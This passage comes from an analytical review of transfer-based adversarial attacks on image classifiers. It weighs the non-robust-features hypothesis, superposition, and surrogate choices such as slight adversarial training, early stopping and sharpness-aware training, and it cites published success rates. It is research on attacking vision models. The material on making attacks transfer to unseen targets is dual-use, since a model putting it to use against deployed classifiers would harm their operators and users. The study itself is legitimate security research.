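The random-label result is weaker evidence. A perturbation toward "cat" might contain a faint trace of a feature that people would recognize, and with random labels no opposing signal would keep a model from learning it. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that the shifted labels rule this out, since any robust feature in that dataset points to the wrong class.

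Eric Wallace, another commenter, suggested that the new network was merely copying the old one, which is known as distillation. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the result holds across architectures, so the new network can't be recovering the old one's weights. If it is copying the old one's features instead, they say, that is what they hypothesized. This seems to me to answer objections of this kind, because copied features wouldn't help on clean images unless they were predictive there.

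For the third premise, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-label images made with ResNet-50. The better an architecture then did on clean test images, the more often ordinary adversarial examples from ResNet-50 fooled a standard model of that architecture. The pattern also held for targeted attacks. This would be expected if some architectures pick up ResNet-50's non-robust features more readily than others. But the comparison covers only five architectures and one surrogate, and it ranks targets rather than surrogates. Architectures similar to ResNet-50 might also score high on both measures for some other reason.

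### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Nakkiran attacks the second premise by making adversarial examples that don't rely on shared features. The surrogate $f$ was a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, and Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet18s, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, from different starting weights. Each step of the attack is

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\left(x_k-\alpha\left(\nabla_x L(f,x_k,y^{\mathrm{tar}})+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\nabla_x L(f_i,x_k,y)\right)\right)$$

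The first gradient moves the surrogate's prediction toward the chosen wrong label. The second keeps the other ten models predicting the true label, which cancels the part of the perturbation that would have fooled them too. Nakkiran then tested the examples on a newly trained ResNet18 and repeated the shifted-label experiment with them. Every attack in the table made the surrogate predict the chosen label at least 98.6% of the time.

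| Attack | Attack budget | New ResNet18 gives the chosen label | Trained on the examples: accuracy with correct labels | Trained on the examples: accuracy with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 per pixel | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 8/255 per pixel | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD | Euclidean length 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack | Euclidean length 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

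So an attacker can fool a network using only weaknesses that other networks don't share. Nakkiran calls these weaknesses bugs and shows that they can arise even when the data contain no fragile pattern. In a toy task, a ResNet18 learned to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A robust classifier for this task exists, but after the network had memorized the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change its prediction on almost any test image.

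Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also argue that Nakkiran's result supports their account of transfer, because new networks trained on the examples that stopped transferring no longer learned anything about clean images. This is a good point, since Nakkiran's attack explicitly suppresses transfer but does not target what a new network would learn from the images.

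Their other reply is less well supported. Nakkiran suggests that PGD perturbations mix a shared component with a random one. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the shared component can't be minor, since networks trained on shifted labels classify by it more often than by the visible content (43.7% against 16.2%). When Nakkiran ran PGD at 8/255, however, the networks classified by the visible content more often (40.4% against 23.7%). How much a network relies on non-robust features evidently depends on the details of the attack.

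### Features that depend on the type of training

All these networks learned from labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features help networks that learn in other ways. They extracted features from a standard supervised classifier, using a method from Ilyas and colleagues that starts from an unrelated image and alters it slightly until the classifier's internal response matches that to the original. They extracted robust features in the same way from an adversarially trained classifier, without the tight limit on the alteration. Then they trained encoders on each set of images by four methods:

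- supervised learning, which uses the labels
- contrastive learning, which brings together the encoder's outputs for altered copies of the same image
- masked image modelling, which fills in hidden parts of an image
- diffusion, which removes added noise

Li and colleagues scored each encoder by training a linear classifier on its output and dividing the accuracy by what the same method achieved with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one type of training.

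The test may put non-robust features at a disadvantage. The altered images still mostly show the unrelated starting image, and nothing leads a method without labels to pick out a faint perturbation over the visible content. The robust images, by contrast, resemble the originals.

The results on transfer matter more for choosing a surrogate. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3 models but poorly between models trained in different ways, even when they shared an architecture. This is consistent with the explanation of transfer, which only requires the surrogate and the target to use the same features, even if those features wouldn't help a third network. But it limits the third premise to networks that learn from similar data in a similar way.

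Part of the gap between types of training comes from what the attacker tries to maximize. When Li and colleagues perturbed images to raise the contrastive loss, classification accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. It fell to 33.2% when they pushed the encoder's output as far as possible from its original value, and to 0.8% when they attacked the classification loss directly.

Li and colleagues also doubt that the data explain as much of the vulnerability as Ilyas and colleagues suggest. Ilyas and colleagues had trained a network in the standard way on images containing only the features of a robust model. Under an attack of Euclidean length 0.25, its accuracy was 48%, compared with 4% for a network trained on ordinary images. Li and colleagues built their own dataset of this kind and used AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. Accuracy under attack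 was about 12%. The attacks differ in kind and size, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but 12% is low enough that much of the vulnerability could come from causes inside the network.

### Superposition

One proposed internal cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one slightly activates others. This interference is usually small, because few features are active in any one image. An attacker can make it add up. If $m$ features each overlap with a target feature by $\epsilon_i$, and the attacker activates each by a small amount $\delta_i$, the target feature changes by

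$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\delta_i\,\epsilon_i$$

With fifty features, overlaps of 0.1 and activations of 0.1, each contributes only 0.01, but together they contribute 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable, using small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. For real images, they fitted sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's internal activity into separate features, to ResNet18 models with different degrees of adversarial training. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust models more accurately, which suggests less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage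 of the network from 126 to 351.

The ResNet18 evidence is indirect, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness. Their experiments also test the vulnerability of single networks, not transfer. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue that adversarial examples transfer because models trained on similar data develop similar patterns of interference, so a perturbation that exploits one model's pattern also works on another's. In synthetic settings where they controlled superposition, PGD found perturbations close to those that the interference pattern predicted.

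This challenges the first premise, because the fragility comes from how the network stores features, which could themselves be robust. Gorton and Lewis can also account for the relabelled images if the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, as they propose. But a new network could learn from these combinations only if it stored its features in a similar way, so this explanation also depends on the link that Stevinson and colleagues propose. They present superposition as a complement to explanations based on the data, and the two are compatible. Both predict more transfer between models trained on similar data. Superposition also suggests choosing a surrogate that compresses its features in the same way as the target.

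### When two models make the same mistake

If two networks rely on the same non-robust features, an adversarial example should often lead them to the same wrong label. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023) therefore distinguish a "same mistake", where the target predicts the same wrong label as the surrogate, from a "different mistake", where it predicts another wrong label. They found that same mistakes were more common, but different mistakes made up a non-trivial share.

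The hypothesis directly fits cases where both networks make the same mistake. They can also make different mistakes if both respond to the altered pattern but give it different weights. A pattern that counts mainly toward "cat" in the surrogate might count toward both "cat" and "frog" in the target, and the rest of the image could then lead the target to choose "frog". Waseda and colleagues conclude that non-robust features can explain both outcomes. But because the hypothesis allows either outcome, it predicts little about a particular pair of models unless someone measures how each uses the features.

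The number of classes also affects how often models make the same mistake. Waseda and colleagues used datasets with ten classes. If two models misclassified an example independently, with every wrong label equally likely, they would choose the same label one time in nine. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they would almost never agree. Transferring a particular mistake is much harder on ImageNet, as Liu and colleagues showed with targeted examples that seldom transferred.

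### What the hypothesis predicts about surrogates

The best surrogate should rely on the same features as the target, so it should have similar training data and a similar type of training. It should also have few weaknesses that the target lacks, because PGD will exploit those as readily as the shared ones. Adversarial examples from a surrogate that has memorized noise in its training set should therefore transfer poorly. This agrees with Demontis and colleagues' finding that examples from strongly regularized surrogates transfer better.

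The effect of adversarial training is harder to explain with this hypothesis. Wang, Zheng and colleagues' adversarially trained Swin-B transferred well to standard targets at 16/255. This is unexpected because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore non-robust features, so a robust surrogate might be expected to miss what standard targets depend on. A partial explanation is that robustness is defined relative to a perturbation budget. A feature that survives a small training budget can still be reversed by a larger attack budget, and standard targets may use that feature too.

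Ilyas and colleagues' theory also implies that adversarial training reduces reliance on fragile features gradually. They analyse two classes whose images follow bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the images vary in each direction. A classifier gives more weight to directions with little variation. For small training budgets under a Euclidean limit, adversarial training replaces $\Sigma$ with

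$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}I+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma+\tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $1/\lambda$ grows with the training budget. In the example with ears and tint, a standard classifier gives the tint 40 times as much weight as the ears. With $1/\lambda=0.01$ the ratio is about 6, and with $1/\lambda=0.1$ the two weights are roughly equal.

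The formula alone doesn't favor a slightly robust surrogate. If every standard network relied on the same tint, the surrogate that relied on it most would transfer best. Slight adversarial training helps only if networks differ more in their most fragile features than in their more robust ones, because removing the most fragile features then leaves the networks with a larger proportion in common. Stopping training early could help for the same reason, if networks learn robust features first. The hypothesis doesn't determine how large the perturbation budget in training should be, and too large a budget would remove features that the target still uses.

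## Slight adversarial training

Developers make a slightly robust model by adversarial training with a budget far below the one they would choose for defence. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested such models as surrogates on ImageNet. They used ResNet50 models that other researchers had trained and released, with training budgets of 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. Each budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation over the whole image, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a budget of 0.1, spread evenly, would change each value by about 0.07 of one level out of 255. An attack budget of 16/255 per colour value allows a perturbation more than 240 times as long. Springer and colleagues chose a training budget of 3 for their adversarially trained targets, which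 is about two levels per value when spread evenly.

### Targeted attacks from a slightly robust surrogate

Springer and colleagues focused on targeted attacks, which rarely transfer from standard surrogates. They took one validation image from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and randomly assigned each a wrong target label, using every label once. Their attack ran for 300 steps at 16/255 and added momentum, random resizing and cropping of the image, and blurring of the gradient to the basic iterative method. They compared several loss functions, including the standard cross-entropy and the logit loss, which simply raises the surrogate's raw score for the target label.

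The targets included eight convolutional networks and several transformers. One transformer was CLIP, which learned to match pictures with short captions and never trained on ImageNet labels. The table gives the percentage of images to which the target assigned the chosen label. Each heading gives the loss function and the surrogate's training budget.

| Target | Logit, 0 | Logit, 0.1 | Logit, 1 | Cross-entropy, 0 | Cross-entropy, 0.1 | Cross-entropy, 1 |
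|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9 | 77.2 | 56.1 | 10.4 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| VGG16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 | 9.6 | 59.4 | 69.3 |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 | 4.6 | 45.8 | 66.6 |
| InceptionV3 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 | 10.6 | 50.8 | 58.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.9 | 52.5 | 47.2 | 6.4 | 32.1 | 46.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 | 40.5 | 78.8 | 69.9 |
| NASNetLarge | 60.3 | 81.6 | 58.3 | 13.1 | 66.0 | 61.3 |
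| EfficientNetB4 | 39.6 | 68.9 | 53.6 | 6.8 | 41.1 | 56.9 |
| ViT (transformer) | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 19.9 |

With the logit loss, replacing the standard surrogate with one adversarially trained at a budget of 0.1 raises the average targeted success rate over the eight convolutional targets from 43.2% to 72.6%, and the rate against ViT from 3.9% to 33.4%. Springer and colleagues did not exclude images that the target model already misclassified, but this has little effect on the targeted rate, because the model rarely gives a clean image the one wrong label, out of 999, that the attack aims for.

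Changing the surrogate also made more difference than changing the loss function. A slightly robust surrogate with ordinary cross-entropy averaged 53.5% on the convolutional targets, higher than the standard surrogate with the better loss.

Springer and colleagues place the peak for convolutional targets at a training budget of about 0.1, but this optimum seems to depend on the attack. In their results with cross-entropy, a budget of 1 beats 0.1 against six of the eight convolutional targets. One possible reason is that cross-entropy gives the attacker a weaker signal once the surrogate assigns high probability to the chosen label, and a more robust surrogate takes longer to reach that point.

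The best budget also depends on the target and is higher for transformers, so an attacker who knows nothing about the target has to compromise. With the logit loss, raising the budget from 0.1 to 1 lowers average success against convolutional targets by about 15 points and raises success against CLIP by about 15. Above 1, success keeps falling against standard targets but rises against adversarially trained ones.

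### The rise and fall on smaller datasets

Zhang and colleagues also found, using plain PGD, that success against standard targets rose at small training budgets and fell at large ones. They trained CIFAR-10 surrogates from scratch with budgets from 0.01 to 1 and fine-tuned ImageNette surrogates from ImageNet models with budgets from 0.05 to 5, repeating each setting with three random seeds. The best training budget differed between the datasets and between attack budgets.

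For each dataset, they reported detailed results for one slightly robust surrogate (on ImageNette, apparently the one with a training budget of 1). Each cell below gives two success rates in per cent, first from a standard surrogate and then from the slightly robust one.

| Dataset and target | Untargeted, 4/255 | Untargeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 8/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
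|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 54.3 → 59.0 | 79.9 → 87.8 | 92.8 → 96.9 | 18.3 → 24.9 | 39.4 → 60.7 | 55.7 → 77.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 42.3 → 50.3 | 71.4 → 82.7 | 90.6 → 95.8 | 12.7 → 18.6 | 32.7 → 52.4 | 53.5 → 74.6 |
| CIFAR-10, InceptionV3 | 53.6 → 53.3 | 80.1 → 84.7 | 93.3 → 96.0 | 20.4 → 21.9 | 43.6 → 55.6 | 60.0 → 72.4 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 70.7 → 65.3 | 93.0 → 92.2 | 98.6 → 98.6 | 34.9 → 32.5 | 68.8 → 72.6 | 85.4 → 88.4 |
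| ImageNette, VGG16 | 11.2 → 14.7 | 28.7 → 52.1 | 61.7 → 96.5 | 2.1 → 2.1 | 10.4 → 22.5 | 33.6 → 84.7 |
| ImageNette, DenseNet121 | 17.5 → 20.5 | 42.7 → 68.7 | 81.4 → 98.8 | 4.1 → 4.0 | 19.6 → 39.3 | 60.3 → 94.1 |
| ImageNette, MobileNetV2 | 7.6 → 15.3 | 18.3 → 59.3 | 49.3 → 97.5 | 0.6 → 1.1 | 4.2 → 26.2 | 19.5 → 88.3 |
| ImageNette, Xception | 8.7 → 15.7 | 18.5 → 52.3 | 44.1 → 95.7 | 2.0 → 2.6 | 5.7 → 25.1 | 19.7 → 89.3 |

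On ImageNette at 8/255, untargeted success against MobileNetV2 rises from 18.3% to 59.3%. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the gains are small, and success against DenseNet121 falls from 70.7% to 65.3%. That drop may be specific to PGD. When Zhang and colleagues ran AutoAttack at the same attack budget, the slightly robust surrogate did a little better against DenseNet121 (61.0% versus 58.6%), though the difference was well within the variation between seeds.

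The benefit of slight adversarial training grows with the attack budget where there is room for improvement. For untargeted attacks on the ImageNette VGG16, the gain is 3.5 points at 4/255, 23.4 at 8/255 and 34.8 at 16/255. Testing only at 4/255 would probably make the method seem minor.

The slightly robust surrogates were almost as accurate as standard ones, so lower accuracy doesn't explain these results. They classified 94.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 94.4% for a standard surrogate. On ImageNette, the figures were 96.0% and 96.7%.

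### The explanation from shared features

The earlier paper *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) had predicted the effect from a distinction between two kinds of non-robust features. The first kind responds to dataset artefacts unrelated to the visible object. The second responds to small parts of a larger, robust pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose within the shape of the dog. The paper describes this second kind as entangled with the robust pattern.

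Two standard networks may learn different parts of the same object, so an attack that alters only the parts the surrogate uses can miss those the target uses. An attack on a slightly robust surrogate has to alter more of the larger pattern, which should disturb whichever parts the target uses. The effect should fade when the surrogate is trained with a large perturbation budget, because it then ignores patterns that standard targets still use.

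Springer and colleagues tested for entanglement by training networks on relabelled images of the kind Ilyas and colleagues had introduced, with the labels shifted so that only the faint perturbations indicated the right class. They then tested these networks on images built to contain only a robust model's features. If fragile and robust features were unrelated, the networks should have scored below chance, because they had learned to associate the visible objects with the wrong labels.

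On ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet reduced to nine animal classes, they scored 22% to 24%, about twice the chance rate of 11%. On CIFAR-10 they scored 11% to 14%, which is weak evidence because the chance rate is 10%.

Springer and colleagues also tested which networks' features other networks share. They extracted one ResNet50's features from CIFAR-10 test images using Ilyas and colleagues' method, which alters an unrelated picture so that the network responds to it as it does to the test image. A separately trained standard ResNet50 gave the altered picture the test image's label 58.3% of the time when the first network was also standard, 79.9% when the first network had a training budget of 1/16, and 56.3% when its budget was 1.

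Springer and colleagues conclude that slightly robust networks learn more universal features. But when the first network is standard, the second may just be responding to what remains of the unrelated picture, a weakness that Li and colleagues' test shares. Springer and colleagues' experiment was in effect another transfer attack, so it can't independently explain why transfer attacks succeed.

They also ran plain PGD from these CIFAR-10 surrogates, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 2. Transfer peaked at a training budget of about 1/16. The gain was slight for untargeted attacks and very large for targeted ones.

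In the later paper, Springer and colleagues compared what networks compute more directly. They perturbed 990 ImageNet pictures, within 16/255, so that the surrogate's second-to-last layer responded to each as it did to one of ten other pictures. They then measured the cosine similarity between the target network's responses to the perturbed picture and to the picture it was meant to imitate. If the networks shared only a few vulnerable features, the chosen label might still transfer, but the full response would not.

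| Target | Training budget 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| EfficientNetB4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.226 | 0.202 | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

The cosines rise and fall much as targeted success does, and the transformers again peak at higher training budgets. The cosines are best compared within a row, because networks differ in how similarly they respond to unrelated pictures. On CIFAR-10 the pattern was weaker and the peak came at a lower training budget, about 0.03 to 0.05. Part of that shift occurs because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 colour values, so a perturbation of the same Euclidean length can change each value more.

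### The explanation from smoothness and shifted data

Zhang and colleagues explain the rise and fall as a trade-off between input smoothness and gradient similarity. Their argument that adversarial training makes a model smoother starts by splitting its loss in two. For a training budget $b$,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le b}L(x+\delta,y)=L(x,y)+\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le b}L(x+\delta,y)-L(x,y)\right]$$

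The first term is the ordinary loss. The bracket is the extra loss that the worst perturbation causes. With $g$ for the gradient and $H$ for the Hessian in the input, a perturbation changes the loss by approximately

$$L(x+\delta,y)-L(x,y)\approx g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

Zhang and colleagues now assume that the training image is a local minimum of the loss, which means that no small change to the image would lower it. There $g=0$, so only the second term remains. It is largest when the whole perturbation points in the direction of greatest curvature, which gives

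$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le b}L(x+\delta,y)-L(x,y)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,b^2\,\lambda_{\max}(H)$$

Adversarial training therefore penalizes the largest eigenvalue, which Zhang and colleagues use to measure smoothness. Doubling the training budget quadruples the penalty.

The assumption is weakest for small budgets. If $g$ isn't zero, the bracket also contains a term of about $b\,\|g\|_2$, and for small enough $b$ this term is the larger one. Fitting the training images better doesn't necessarily help. Take a two-class logistic classifier whose score is linear in the image with weights $w$, and let $p$ be the probability it gives the true label. Then

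$$\|g\|_2=(1-p)\,\|w\|_2,\qquad \lambda_{\max}(H)=p\,(1-p)\,\|w\|_2^2$$

As $p$ approaches 1, the gradient and the curvature shrink to zero together. The curvature term is larger than the gradient term only when $b\,\|w\|_2$ exceeds $2/p$, so the perturbation must be able to move the score by at least 2. For smaller perturbations, adversarial training acts mainly as a penalty on gradient length.

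The conclusion can still hold despite this objection, because in the same example, shrinking $w$ to shorten the gradient reduces the curvature at a given $p$ even faster. Zhang and colleagues' measurements on real networks are consistent with this. The average largest eigenvalue dropped steeply over the smallest training budgets, then levelled off because the models were already very smooth.

Gradient similarity to standard targets, meanwhile, declined gradually over the whole range. A small budget makes the surrogate much smoother and reduces similarity only a little, so transfer improves. Raising an already large budget adds hardly any smoothness but continues to reduce similarity.

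Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall in similarity to a shift in the training data. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible images, and adversarial perturbations tend to push them out of it. A larger perturbation budget in training allows more of these unnatural images. A network fitted to them learns from a different distribution than the target did, so its gradients should agree less with the target's.

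A ResNet18 surrogate adversarially trained with a budget of only 0.01 was about as well aligned with a standard VGG16 as a standard surrogate was (a cosine similarity of 0.139 against 0.141), and better aligned with an adversarially trained VGG16 (0.178 against 0.131). Data augmentations unrelated to attacks tended to reduce similarity to standard targets.

However, none of these measurements shows how large the shift is. One would expect the same decline if larger training budgets simply removed features that standard targets use.

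### What would separate the explanations

The two groups' measurements seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that slight adversarial training makes a surrogate's gradients agree less with the target's, while Springer and colleagues found that it makes whole patterns of response transfer better. If the training moved the surrogate toward shared features, one might expect gradient agreement to rise too. The conflict may come from where each group measured. Zhang and colleagues compared gradients at the clean image, where the most fragile features may dominate. Springer and colleagues tested responses at the end of a long attack at 16/255, where a smoother surrogate could do better even if its features were no more widely shared.

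Surrogates trained with a penalty on their input gradients transferred better than standard ones at nearly equal gradient similarity. They look like a cleaner test because they never train on adversarial examples. But Zhang and colleagues also found that the gradients of penalized and adversarially trained surrogates agree unusually well, so the penalty may remove the same fragile features as adversarial training.

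A better experiment would change one factor and hold the other fixed. An attacker can smooth a standard surrogate without retraining it by averaging its gradient over many slightly altered copies of the image. If smoothness is what matters, this should close most of the gap to a slightly robust surrogate. Springer and colleagues' attack already did something similar through random resizing and momentum, yet examples from the slightly robust surrogate still transferred much better. This is some evidence against smoothness alone as the explanation, although they didn't measure how much smoothing the attack provided.

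The converse experiment would use Ilyas and colleagues' method to train an ordinary network on images that contain only the features a slightly robust model uses. If adversarial examples made on this network transferred well despite a rough loss, the features would explain the transfer. Neither Springer and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tried this.

A surrogate's curvature is the same whatever the target, so smoothness alone can't explain why the best training budget is higher for ViT and CLIP targets than for convolutional ones. The trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity could explain it if the surrogate's similarity to transformers declines more slowly as the budget grows, or even rises at first. Zhang and colleagues tracked similarity only for convolutional targets. Measuring it for ViT across Springer and colleagues' ten surrogates would take fairly little compute,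 since the weights are public. A slower decline would still need explaining, and shared features would be an obvious candidate.

Both groups also used only ResNets as their slightly robust surrogates, so their results don't show whether a slightly robust transformer would gain as much or have a similar best training budget.

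## Early stopping, flat minima and weight averaging

Slight adversarial training changes the images a surrogate learns from. An attacker can instead train on ordinary images and change when training stops or which weights it ends with. A network passes through many thousands of weight settings during training, and the last one is seldom the best for transfer.

### Surrogates from the middle of training

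In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) trained five convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights after each epoch. They considered a network fully trained at the epoch with the lowest loss on held-out images, which fell between epochs 80 and 89. When they used one ResNet18 to attack another, adversarial examples from surrogates at about epochs 20 to 40 transferred best to targets at almost every stage of training.

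The attack budget was 0.05, about 13/255. Transfer was measured by the target's accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean better transfer, and images the target misclassifies even without an attack count as successes for the attacker. Under the basic iterative attack, a GoogLeNet target kept 35.4% accuracy when the surrogate was a fully trained ResNet18, and 5.6% when the surrogate came from the best intermediate epoch of the same training run. The same change lowered the accuracy of a separately trained ResNet18 target from 22.4% to 2.2%. Even ILA, an attack that strengthens the perturbation's effect on an inner layer, left the ResNet18 target with 10.0% accuracy when it started from the fully trained surrogate, so picking an earlier epoch helped more than picking a better attack.

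Early stopping helped less consistently on ImageNet. With a DenseNet121 surrogate and a momentum attack, it lowered a ResNet18 target's accuracy under attack from 17.1% to 5.3%. With a MobileNetV2 surrogate, it made little difference, and transfer was slightly worse against three of the five targets. Miller and Vosoughi chose the best epoch using the same results they reported, which slightly overstates the benefit. But for every attack except one, the best epoch was the same across targets, so an attacker could find it by attacking models of their own.

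In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) chose the stopping epoch using separate images and separate targets. They attacked only images that all the targets classified correctly, using a basic iterative attack with a budget of 4/255. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples from a ResNet-50 surrogate fooled ten targets 56.1% of the time on average after all 150 epochs, and 70.2% when training stopped at epoch 54. On ImageNet, stopping at epoch 66 of 90 raised the average only from 17.8% to 20.0%. For the two vision transformers among the ImageNet targets, success levelled off late in training instead of falling.

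### Do networks learn robust features first?

Gubri and colleagues trace the usual explanation for why early stopping helps transfer to three 2021 papers, by Benz and colleagues, by Chaoning Zhang and colleagues, and by Nitin. According to this explanation, a network learns mainly robust features at first and non-robust ones later. Stopping early therefore leaves a surrogate that relies more on robust features, which are less brittle and more widely shared between models, though a large enough perturbation can still reverse them.

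Gubri and colleagues tested this with the CIFAR-10 datasets that Ilyas and colleagues had built to contain mostly robust or mostly non-robust features. They trained a ResNet-50 surrogate on each dataset and used it to attack ordinary targets after every epoch. They argue that if the explanation were right, transfer from the robust-feature surrogate should fall during training and transfer from the non-robust one should rise. Instead, transfer from both surrogates followed a curve of the same shape as for a surrogate trained on ordinary images, with peaks around epochs 50 and 100 and a decline afterwards.

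I don't find this test decisive. A surrogate trained on only one kind of feature can't show which kind a network learns first when both are present. The surrogate could also overfit late in training for reasons unrelated to that order.

The second test is better because the surrogate was trained on ordinary images. Gubri and colleagues attacked four ResNet-50 targets, one trained on robust features and three on different non-robust datasets. If the surrogate keeps learning non-robust features as it trains, it should become steadily better at fooling the last three. But the surrogate from the same training epoch was best against all four targets.

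This is strong evidence that early stopping doesn't improve transfer by preventing the surrogate from replacing robust features with non-robust ones. It doesn't establish the order in which networks learn features, because Gubri and colleagues use transfer to measure how similar two networks' features are, and transfer also depends on how well the attack works on the surrogate. If late training made the surrogate's loss rougher, success could fall against every target even while the surrogate came to share more features with some of them. A narrower version of the hypothesis may still be true. Chaoning Zhang and colleagues blame "very non-robust features" in their title, and a network could learn the most fragile patterns last without losing any robust ones.

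### The learning rate and the sharpness of the loss

Gubri and colleagues noticed that transfer peaked just after the learning rate dropped. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. Their CIFAR-10 schedule divided it by ten at epochs 50 and 100, and the best surrogate for each of the ten targets came from epochs 51 to 55.

To check that this wasn't a coincidence of timing, they trained five more surrogates, each with a single learning rate drop at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. Transfer peaked after the drop every time, though the peak was weaker for the drop at epoch 25, when the network was still in its initial phase of fast learning. With a constant learning rate, transfer plateaued without peaking.

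They also measured the sharpness of the training loss, using the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian with respect to the weights and the Hessian's trace, which sums the curvature over all directions. Both measures fell abruptly each time the learning rate dropped, and transfer rose at the same moment. Afterwards, the loss kept falling while sharpness slowly increased and transfer declined.

Gubri and colleagues picture the loss as a valley. While the learning rate is high, each step overshoots the bottom and the weights bounce between the walls. After the learning rate drops, the weights can descend, and transfer is best soon after they start descending. With more training, they sink into a deep, narrow hole, where the features they encode are too specific to that one network. When individual steps were measured, those before each drop overshot the lowest point more than those after it, which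 fits the first part of this picture.

But a drop in the learning rate changes more than sharpness, and two curves can move at the same time without one causing the other. Changing the sharpness directly is a better test.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

SAM is a training method that does this. Let $\theta$ be the weights and $L(\theta)$ the training loss. The sharpness at $\theta$ is the largest rise in loss that a change in the weights of length at most $\rho$ can cause:

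$$\max_{\|e\|_2\le\rho}L(\theta+e)-L(\theta)$$

Adding this to the loss itself gives the quantity that SAM minimizes:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|e\|_2\le\rho}L(\theta+e)$$

The form is the same as in adversarial training, except that the worst-case change is to the weights instead of the images. Finding the true maximum would take too long, so SAM approximates it at each training step $t$:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights $\theta_t$.
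2. Move uphill by a distance $\rho$, which gives the shift $e_t=\rho\,\nabla L(\theta_t)/\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|_2$.
3. Compute the gradient again at the shifted weights $\theta_t+e_t$.
4. Go back to $\theta_t$ and step downhill using the second gradient:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\left(\nabla L(\theta_t+e_t)+\lambda\theta_t\right)$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero. SAM computes two gradients per step, so training takes about twice as much compute.

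A network with one weight shows why SAM avoids narrow minima. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}h\theta^2$, with curvature $h$ and its minimum at zero, and ignore weight decay. Ordinary training takes smaller steps as it nears the minimum, because the gradient $h\theta$ shrinks. SAM computes the gradient a distance $\rho$ farther up the slope, so even beside the minimum it takes a step of about $\eta h\rho$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the curvature is a hundred times larger, so is this step. The weight can therefore settle in a wide minimum but keeps jumping around in a narrow one and may leave it.

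Gubri and colleagues compared seven methods that reduce sharpness. One was stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages the weights from several points late in training. The others were SAM and five relatives:

- ASAM scales the neighbourhood to the size of the weights.
- GSAM uses only part of the uphill gradient.
- AGSAM combines ASAM and GSAM.
- WASAM combines SAM with weight averaging.
- LookSAM saves time by recomputing the uphill shift only once every five steps.

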